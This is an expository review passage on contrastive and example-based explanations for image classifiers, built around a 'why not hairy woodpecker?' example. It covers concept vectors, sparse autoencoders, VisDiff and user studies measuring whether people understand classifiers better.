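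The medical results are less conclusive. When a classifier mislabelled 24 pictures of one skin condition on dark skin, the method identified dark skin as a source of the error in 23 of them. The training data contained only 24 pictures of that condition on dark skin, compared with 259 on the lightest skin. A dermatologist found the explanations plausible, but unlike in the snow example, nobody knew the correct answer in advance.

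The program can only return concepts on its list. When Abid and colleagues left the planted concept off the list, the program returned related ones. These may still help a developer but could easily mislead a user.

### When two concepts overlap

Adding a concept vector can change more than the concept it is named after. Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, the query sample is at $(0,0)$, and the classifier outputs "hairy woodpecker" whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5. The vector for "feeder" is $(0,1)$. The vector for "long bill" is $(0.8,0.6)$, because many of the long-billed birds in the pictures used to learn it were on feeders.

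Adding "long bill" once moves the query sample to $(0.8,0.6)$ and changes the label, so the program reports that the bill was too short. But the label changed entirely because of the second coordinate, which is the feeder direction. Moving the query sample along $(1,0)$ strengthens its match with "long bill" without affecting its match with "feeder", and the label never changes, however far the sample moves.

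Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address this problem when erasing concepts. They set the strength of the chosen concepts to zero and try to keep the strength of all the others unchanged. They get the concept vectors from CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in the same latent space, so they can get a vector for "harbour" from a few captions, without annotated pictures. A linear map connects the classifier's latent space with CLIP's.

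The program then searches for minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the label, which are concept versions of Ignatiev and colleagues' contrastive explanations. It also searches for minimal sets that preserve the label when everything else is erased, which are concept versions of their sufficient reasons. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the label.

A set can contain several concepts, which matters when no single erasure changes the label. To save time, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original. They can then check each candidate by running the final part of the network once.

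Even so, some erasure procedures change more than the concept being erased. One of the older procedures tested first rebuilds the latent vector from a few concepts. With one type of network, this rebuilding often changed the label before anything had been erased, so the procedure was dropped for that type. An explanation from such a procedure might attribute a change to "harbour" when the rebuilding caused it.

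Erasure also does not fully answer the woodpecker user's question. It counts a change to any other label, and removing "short bill" is not the same as adding "long bill". *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a network that labelled a picture "driveway". Removing a concept from its latent vectors left the label unchanged. Adding another concept then changed the label to "apartment building" in one trial and "runway" in another, though the network gave "apartment building" a probability of only 22%.

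### Features that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need for a fixed list of concepts. It is a second network that splits each latent vector $v$ into many features, most of which are zero for any one picture, and then rebuilds $v$ from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(v-b)+a\big),\qquad \hat v=W_d f+b .$$

Here $W_e$, $W_d$, $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat v$ and penalises using many features.

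Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one with 24,576 features on CLIP's image network. The features have no names at first. Researchers look at the parts of pictures that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a name, such as "blue feathers". They then test it by changing the feature's value from $f_j$ to $f_j'$, rebuilding the vector, and adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to copy:

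$$v'=(v-\hat v)+\hat v'=v+(f_j'-f_j)\,d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction in latent space that belongs to feature $j$. The original vector therefore changes only along this direction. If the feature keeps its value, the vector stays exactly the same, which avoids the problem with rebuilding that Canizales and colleagues encountered.

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. This is close to what the woodpecker user wants, and the researchers ran the classifier again. But it is a single example, using a feature they picked by hand, and they report no success rate for such changes. They acknowledge that finding suitable features still takes manual work.

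*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) offers broader but less specific evidence. Setting the most active features to zero, or reversing their signs, sharply reduced classification accuracy. The features carry information that affects the labels, but this doesn't show that any one of them is named correctly.

The name is still a person's interpretation of a group of pictures. The direction for "blue feathers" might also respond to something else that blue jays have in common. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) says that it is still difficult to establish precisely what such a feature means. It changes the feature, reconstructs the visual effect, and uses that effect as evidence for the name.

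The list of features can also be incomplete, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes in a study of language models. Anything an autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in $v-\hat v$, which Stevens and colleagues' procedure adds back unchanged. If a classifier relied on something in that remainder, changing the features one by one would not reveal it.

### Comparing the query sample with a cluster

Concepts also make it easier to compare the query sample with a whole cluster, so the oddities of a single neighbour matter less. The invented figures below show how this could work for the woodpecker.

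| Concept | Query sample | Nearest hairy woodpecker | Share of hairy cluster | Share of downy cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bill | No | Yes | 95% | 5% |
| Thick trunk | No | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| Feeder | No | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Snow | Yes | No | 40% | 40% |

The nearest hairy woodpecker differs from the query sample in all four concepts. The feeder and the snow are equally common in both clusters, so those two differences are probably peculiar to this pair of photographs. The bill and the trunk remain as possible differences between the clusters.

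The table still doesn't show which of the two affects the classifier. If hairy woodpeckers often perch on thick trunks in the training photographs, the classifier may have learned to use thick trunks to identify the species, or the trunks may have no effect on its predictions.

*SCALE* (2026) uses a group in a similar way to explain classifiers of cancer slides. It trains a sparse autoencoder on small tiles of the slides and finds the ten tiles that activate each feature most strongly. It then averages all the features of those ten tiles, not only the one used to select them, and moves the slide's representation towards that average. It uses all the features because the appearance of tissue may depend on several of them together.

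The average still contains anything the ten tiles share, which could include stain colour as well as cell shape. Since the method changes many features at once, a change of label would not show which one caused it.

### Letting a language model describe the difference

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, do without a list of concepts altogether. Their program, VisDiff, compares two sets of pictures and writes descriptions that fit the first set better than the second:

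1. Draw 20 pictures from each set and write a caption for each.
2. Give the captions to a language model, GPT-4, and ask it to suggest differences. Repeat this with other samples.
3. Use CLIP to measure how well each suggestion matches every picture in both sets.
4. Discard suggestions that do not separate the sets to a statistically significant degree, and rank the rest by how well they do.

The last two steps protect against suggestions that are true of only a few pictures. If one of the 20 pictures shows a birthday party, GPT-4 may suggest birthday parties as a difference, but that suggestion will rank low if the other pictures show no parties.

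Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of sets with known differences, giving half credit for partly correct descriptions. On the hardest pairs, such as sushi with salmon and sushi with tuna, its first suggestion scored 61% on average, and the best of its top five scored 80%. They also tried subtracting the average latent vectors of the two sets and asking a model to describe the result. The first suggestion from this method scored only 12% on the same pairs, which supports the earlier point that subtracting vectors does not produce a semantic difference.

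VisDiff describes how two sets of images differ, without using the classifier. A researcher can involve the classifier by using its predictions to form the two sets. Dunlap and colleagues compared pictures that two networks had both mislabelled with pictures they had labelled correctly. One of the top descriptions of the mislabelled pictures was "people interacting with objects".

A follow-up check used a separate program to detect people in the pictures. One network was right for 67.2% of the pictures with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other for 68.8% and 72.3%. This confirms that the networks do slightly worse when people are present, but not that the people cause the errors. Pictures with people may also be more cluttered. Removing the people from the pictures and running the networks again would be a better test of the cause.

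A multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, could compare the user's photograph with one of a hairy woodpecker, but these models have had trouble with fine differences. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o described them poorly. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) found that comparing pairs was the hardest of its tasks, with GPT-5 doing best.

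The problem persists in newer models. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) tested 11 of them on pairs of similar pictures, with four possible answers for each pair: the real difference, two plausible but wrong ones, and "no difference". Their performance was uneven, and they kept failing on subtle changes in noise and texture. Grok 4.3 did much worse on these changes than large open models such as Kimi K3.

A multimodal model's weakness with texture is a problem here because a faint texture may have determined the label. The model may also have learned in training that hairy woodpeckers have longer bills, so its description may mention the bill whether or not the bill affected this classifier. Better visual perception would fix only the first problem.

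### Changing what the name refers to

Suppose one of these methods has suggested "longer bill" and "thicker trunk" as answers to "why not hairy woodpecker?". A program can test them by changing each one separately in the query sample, then both together, and running the classifier each time. The results might look like this:

| Change to the query sample | Probability of "hairy woodpecker" |
|---|---|
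| None | 20% |
| Longer bill | 24% |
| Thicker trunk | 61% |
| Both | 66% |

Here the bill differs between the species but has little effect on the classifier, while changing the trunk alone changes the label. The accurate answer to the user is therefore "the trunk was too thin", even though trunk thickness is not a difference between the species. If the probability had risen above 50% only when both were changed, the explanation would have to name both.

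One photograph could be unusual, so a developer would want to repeat the test on photographs of many downy woodpeckers. The developer also needs a control, because a large enough change in almost any direction may flip a label. If moving the latent vector the same distance in random directions flips the label just as often, the test provides little evidence that trunks in particular affect the label.

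It also matters where the program makes the change. Editing the photograph tests the whole classifier but risks unintended changes. Editing the latent vector is more precise but skips the layers that turn the photograph into that vector. If adding the "long bill" direction to the latent vector flips the label but lengthening only the bill in the photograph does not, the direction probably represents something other than the bill.

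## Do people understand a classifier better when examples come with differences?

Suppose tests have shown that the woodpecker tool relies on the trunk's thickness and hardly at all on the bill. A user sees a photograph of a hairy woodpecker on a thick trunk, either with a note about the trunk or without one. Only an experiment with people can show what users learn from each display. Researchers who run such experiments measure at least four different outcomes, and often call them all "understanding".

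| Outcome | What participants do | How they could do well without understanding the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate how clear, helpful or convincing the explanation is | The explanation is easy to read |
| Accuracy on the task | Name the species, or say whether the tool's label is right | They know about birds |
| Predicting the output | Say which label the classifier will give | They know about birds, and the classifier is usually right |
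| Naming a change | Say what change to the input would flip the label | The classifier happens to use the feature that separates the species |

Only the last two outcomes directly measure counterfactual understanding. An experienced birdwatcher would probably identify the bird correctly but then say, wrongly, that a longer bill would change this classifier's label. Predictions are most informative when the test includes edited photographs or ones the classifier gets wrong, because people can often predict the other labels from knowledge of birds alone.

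### Ratings of examples and counterfactuals

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online platform where a neural network tries to guess what people draw. If someone draws an avocado and the network doesn't recognise it, a normative explanation shows training drawings of avocados, the intended class. A comparative explanation shows drawings from competing classes, such as pears. The foil here is "avocado", so the normative explanation is the one that contains examples of the foil.

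When the network failed to recognise their drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its ability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the network. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people. Someone who learns that the network confuses avocados with pears may reasonably think less of it, so a low rating doesn't mean that the user learned nothing. The ratings also don't show whether either group could have predicted the network's next guess.

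Counterfactuals have also had mixed ratings. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who received no explanation. They also reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw which features had mattered. Eleven participants called example-based explanations easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications, though twelve said similar things about rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and case-based reasoning, with 286 participants, and emphasises the benefits of counterfactuals. The two studies set people different tasks, so we may not be able to conclude much about counterfactuals in general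 from their disagreement.

Some researchers study how convincing an explanation is, as Gates, Leake and Wilkerson did in *Cases are King*, a study of different ways to retrieve and present past cases. But a convincing explanation isn't always a good thing. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that similar cases made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct. The cases may have shown people why a mistake was understandable, as when a badly written seven labeled "1" resembles several ones, but this leaves a person who is supposed to catch the mistake worse off.

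### Neighbours from one class or from several

Three studies with overlapping teams measured how well people catch such mistakes. Participants saw a photograph with the classifier's label and either accepted or rejected it. Their decisions measure accuracy on the task, because the right answer depends on what is in the photograph.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 non-experts, about half on the 1,000 varied categories of ImageNet and the others on 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence and, before each question, a definition of the label with three random training photographs. One group also saw the three training photographs with the same label closest to the query sample. The study therefore tests whether close examples add anything to random ones.

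On ImageNet, the group with close examples answered 76.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for the group without them. On dogs, close examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, a statistically significant difference. Two thirds of the test images were mislabelled, some because the researchers had altered them to fool the classifier, so anything that encouraged people to accept labels made them less accurate. Most people can tell a parrot from a parachute without help, but they can be led to accept the wrong breed for a dog when three similar dogs appear beside it.

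*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) then tested explanations that mark the matching parts. Its two new classifiers choose neighbours by comparing five pairs of patches, for instance a patch around the head in each photograph. One compares patches before pairing them, and the other pairs them first. Both use the marked patches to compute the label. Half of the labels in the study were wrong. The study kept the results of 709 people, about 60 for each kind of explanation on each set of images.

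| Shown with the label | Correct answers, birds | Correct answers, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Compare, then pair: patches not marked | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Compare, then pair: patches marked | 67.6% | 78.9% |
| Pair, then compare: patches not marked | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| Pair, then compare: patches marked | 69.7% | 77.2% |

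Most rows involve different classifiers, which made different mistakes on different images, so differences in accuracy between those rows are hard to interpret. The clearest comparison is between the same neighbours with and without marked patches. Marking the patches raised accuracy on birds by about four percentage points with either classifier, and made no significant difference on ImageNet. This fits the finding that people notice differences between corresponding parts most easily, though the boxes marked similarities, and people still had to find the differences themselves.

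Ordinary neighbours again made people too trusting. People who saw them rejected only 33.2% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41.2% for people who saw no neighbours and 53.5% for those who saw the best of the marked versions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because a nearest neighbour resembles the query sample by design, even when the label is wrong. They also suspect that some boxes made people suspicious by showing that the classifier had matched pieces of background. If so, those people had learned something about the classifier, but the study measured only whether they judged the label correctly.

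All of these examples had the label that the classifier gave. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people five neighbours from that class with showing them one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes. The second display is likely to include the user's foil. Thirty-three people saw the first display and 27 saw the second. Each person judged 30 photographs of birds, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of correctly and wrongly labelled images.

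| | Five neighbours from one class | One neighbour from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |

The overall gain of ten points is large for a change that takes up no extra space on the screen. Part of it came from people being more suspicious in general, since those who saw five classes also rejected about 20% of the correct labels, compared with 9%. But the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct labels grew from about 13 to 29 points, which suggests people also got better at telling them apart.

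Whether the second display helps in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The bird classifier was right 88.6% of the time, rather than half the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, about 83% of their answers would be correct with neighbours from one class and 76% with neighbours from five. Accepting every label would beat both. The five-class display would do better only if the classifier were wrong more than about 29% of the time. These figures are rough, because people might well become less suspicious of a classifier that was usually right. But a user who asks "why not hairy woodpecker?" already doubts the label and is probably asking about a harder case than average.

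This is the best evidence that examples of other labels help people, but it comes from a question about birds rather than about the classifier. Someone who decides "that's not a Caspian tern" because another photograph looks more like the bird is using the examples to identify the bird. The examples would be just as useful for this if the classifier had based its label on the sky in the photograph.

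### Finding the decisive factor and predicting the output

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers, 2021) compares two kinds of contrastive explanation for a system that gives advice. Rule-based explanations state a rule, which makes the decision boundary explicit. Example-based explanations refer to past situations in which the advice turned out to be right or wrong. People who received rules were better at identifying which factor in a situation had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the system would do.

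People can find the decisive factor and still fail to predict the output, because a factor that decides one case may not decide the next. In the nearest-centre example, the same change flipped the label of one input but not of another. Identifying the factor also doesn't specify a change, which requires a direction and preferably an amount. For example, someone who identifies the trunk as the decisive factor still has to specify a change that can be tested, such as a thicker trunk.

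*Evaluating XAI* also observes that rules are factual and do little to convince people that the advice is correct. A past case in which the advice worked gives people a reason to trust it. A researcher who asked only which explanation people found more convincing might therefore prefer the examples, even though the rules better showed what the system had used.

Ma and colleagues' test of prototypes was more encouraging, since showing several patches per prototype helped participants pick the network's label. But participants were picking the label for the same image that the prototypes explained, so the display contained part of the answer. Asking them to predict the label of a new photograph without prototypes would better show what they had learned.

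### Adjusting a known case step by step

None of these studies gave people a measured difference between an example and the query sample. House valuers do this routinely. To estimate a price, they find similar houses with known prices, called comparables, and adjust each price for the ways in which the house differs from the one they are valuing. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, turn this into an explanation of a model's predictions:

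1. Start from a comparable and its actual price.
2. Change one attribute, such as the living area, to the value of the house in question. Adjust the price by roughly the amount by which this changes the model's prediction.
3. Do the same for the next attribute, starting from the changed house, until every attribute matches.
4. Repeat this for each comparable, and average the adjusted prices, with more weight for comparables that were more similar to begin with.

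The sequence of changed houses is called a trace. Each stretch of it is linear, so on stretch $\tau$ the estimate is $\tilde y_\tau(x)=w_\tau^{\top}x+b_\tau$, where $x$ holds the attributes, and neighbouring stretches meet at their ends. A program fits the weights and the turning points to the model's predictions by minimising

$$L=\lambda_F L_F+\lambda_S L_S+\lambda_D L_D+\lambda_M L_M+\lambda_E L_E .$$

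The term $L_F$ penalises departures from the model's predictions. The other four terms favour a trace that is easy to read, but giving them more weight makes it less faithful. $L_S$ penalises large total changes to the attributes, which tends to leave fewer changes, and $L_D$ penalises changing the same attribute more than once. $L_M$ discourages changes of direction, and $L_E$ discourages very unequal steps in the price.

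In an illustration from the paper, the comparable house sold for $600,000. It is larger than the house in question, in slightly worse condition, and a little farther from downtown.

| Attribute changed | From | To | Adjustment | Price so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | $600,000 |
| Living area (square feet) | 1,180 | 910 | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition | 3 | 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
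| Distance to downtown (miles) | 2.39 | 2.34 | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

The small discrepancies come from rounding. A second comparable sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price is $662,300. Weighted at 46% and 54%, the two adjusted prices average about $620,200. Without the adjustments, the same weights would give $659,400.

Unlike the comparable alone, the trace shows that being about 80 metres closer to downtown adds $44,800, while a better condition adds hardly anything. A user might well find this strange and ask whether the model handles distance sensibly.

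The trace may also be at fault. The model predicts $554,400 for the comparable and $504,600 for the house in question, a drop of $49,800, but the three steps in the trace add up to a drop of only $29,200. The trace therefore follows the model rather loosely in this illustration, and the amount it assigns to distance may not quite match the amount the model would assign.

The amounts can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a model multiplies a size score by a location score. If both scores rise from 1 to 2, the result rises from 1 to 4. Whichever score changes first adds 1, and the other adds 2. A user who saw only one order would conclude that one attribute matters twice as much as the other, although the model treats them alike.

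### The study with 330 people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: comparables alone, comparables with a linear formula fitted to them, comparables with a single set of linear adjustments, or comparables with traces. The number of comparables varied from one to four. For each case, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint as the estimate.

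People shown traces made significantly smaller errors and gave significantly narrower ranges than people shown the other displays. Across all displays, errors fell when the number of comparables rose from one to two, stayed low with three, and rose again with four. The ranges also narrowed from one to two comparables, but no further after that. Two or three examples were enough. This result is useful for designers of other example-based explanations, although it may not carry over from tables to photographs.

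Participants did not clearly find the traces more helpful or easier to use, so measuring only satisfaction would have missed the benefit. A summary table in the paper lists a gain in the perceived helpfulness of the comparables, but the effect misses the researchers' threshold for significance, and the text reports no significant differences. The detailed steps tended to get lower ratings than other parts of the display.

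The benefit may not have come from understanding. In a separate test without people, the trace-adjusted prices were closer to the true prices than those from the other methods, and closer to each other, so participants who simply copied them would have had smaller errors and narrower ranges. An earlier study with 25 students gives some reason to suspect copying. Several students called the traces overwhelming, and they typically kept the steps hidden. One came to trust the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and later admitted to feeling "lazy looking at the expanded table". Others used the steps, and one liked having "fewer things to look at each step".

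A study could separate the two explanations by showing some participants the final adjusted prices without letting them open the steps. If they did as well as participants who could open the steps, the better estimates would account for the gain. Zhang and colleagues' group with linear adjustments doesn't settle this, because its adjusted prices were both less accurate and less detailed.

### Experts' doubts about hypothetical houses

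Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five real-estate professionals with three to seven years of experience in valuation. The professionals liked changing one attribute at a time, which matches how they work, and they took a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable was unsuitable. But one objected that the hypothetical houses between the comparable and the target "lack real market prices and aren't reliable", so basing the next adjustment on them may add uncertainty. Another welcomed these houses as extra reference points, because real comparables are often hard to find.

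The objection is right about the market, because nobody has bought the house in the middle of the trace. Its price comes partly from the model, so treating it as another sale would use the model's own estimate as evidence that the model is right. The experts wanted the display to mark such houses clearly as hypothetical.

The objection that an example is hypothetical has much less force if the aim is to explain the model. The model's prediction for a hypothetical house is a fact about the model, and anyone with access can check it by entering the house's attributes. The same holds for a photograph in which a program has thickened the trunk. The photograph isn't in the training set, but the classifier's label for it is real. The hypothetical case still has to be plausible.

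### From a price to a missing label

*Comparables XAI* is the most direct test so far of adding differences to examples, but it gives only indirect evidence about "why not?" questions. Participants estimated numbers, so there was no foil and no boundary to cross. They were also trying to match the true price or salary, not the model's prediction, and no one asked them what change would alter the prediction. Finally, the data was in a table whose attributes already had names, such as "living area" and "condition". With photographs, finding names for the differences is a large part of the problem.

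Zhang and colleagues propose extending the method to classifiers by tracking the probability of a label instead of a price. Suppose a photograph of a hairy woodpecker differs from the query sample only in having a longer bill and a thicker trunk, and the tool responds to these two features as in the earlier test. The label changes only when the program makes the trunk thinner, whether it does so before or after shortening the bill. The method resembles copying features from an unlike neighbour, except that it starts from the neighbour and ends at the query sample.

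People could also run such tests themselves. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues describe an interface for a classifier of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). It shows information about a recording's nearest neighbours next to an editor, where the user can make a medically meaningful change to the recording and see how the output changes. With a similar editor, the woodpecker user could find out that the bill hardly matters, provided they also thought to change the trunk.

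A trial that measured counterfactual understanding directly could use a classifier with a planted rule, such as relying on trunk thickness, so that knowing about birds would not help. One group would see downy woodpeckers, another would see hairy woodpeckers, and a third would see the same hairy woodpeckers with the tested difference named. Everyone would then predict the labels of new photographs without explanations, including hairy woodpeckers on thin trunks, and name one change to each photograph that would flip its label. The researchers could score both answers by running the classifier on the original and changed photographs. If the second group did as well as the third, people would be able to find the relevant difference without having it named.
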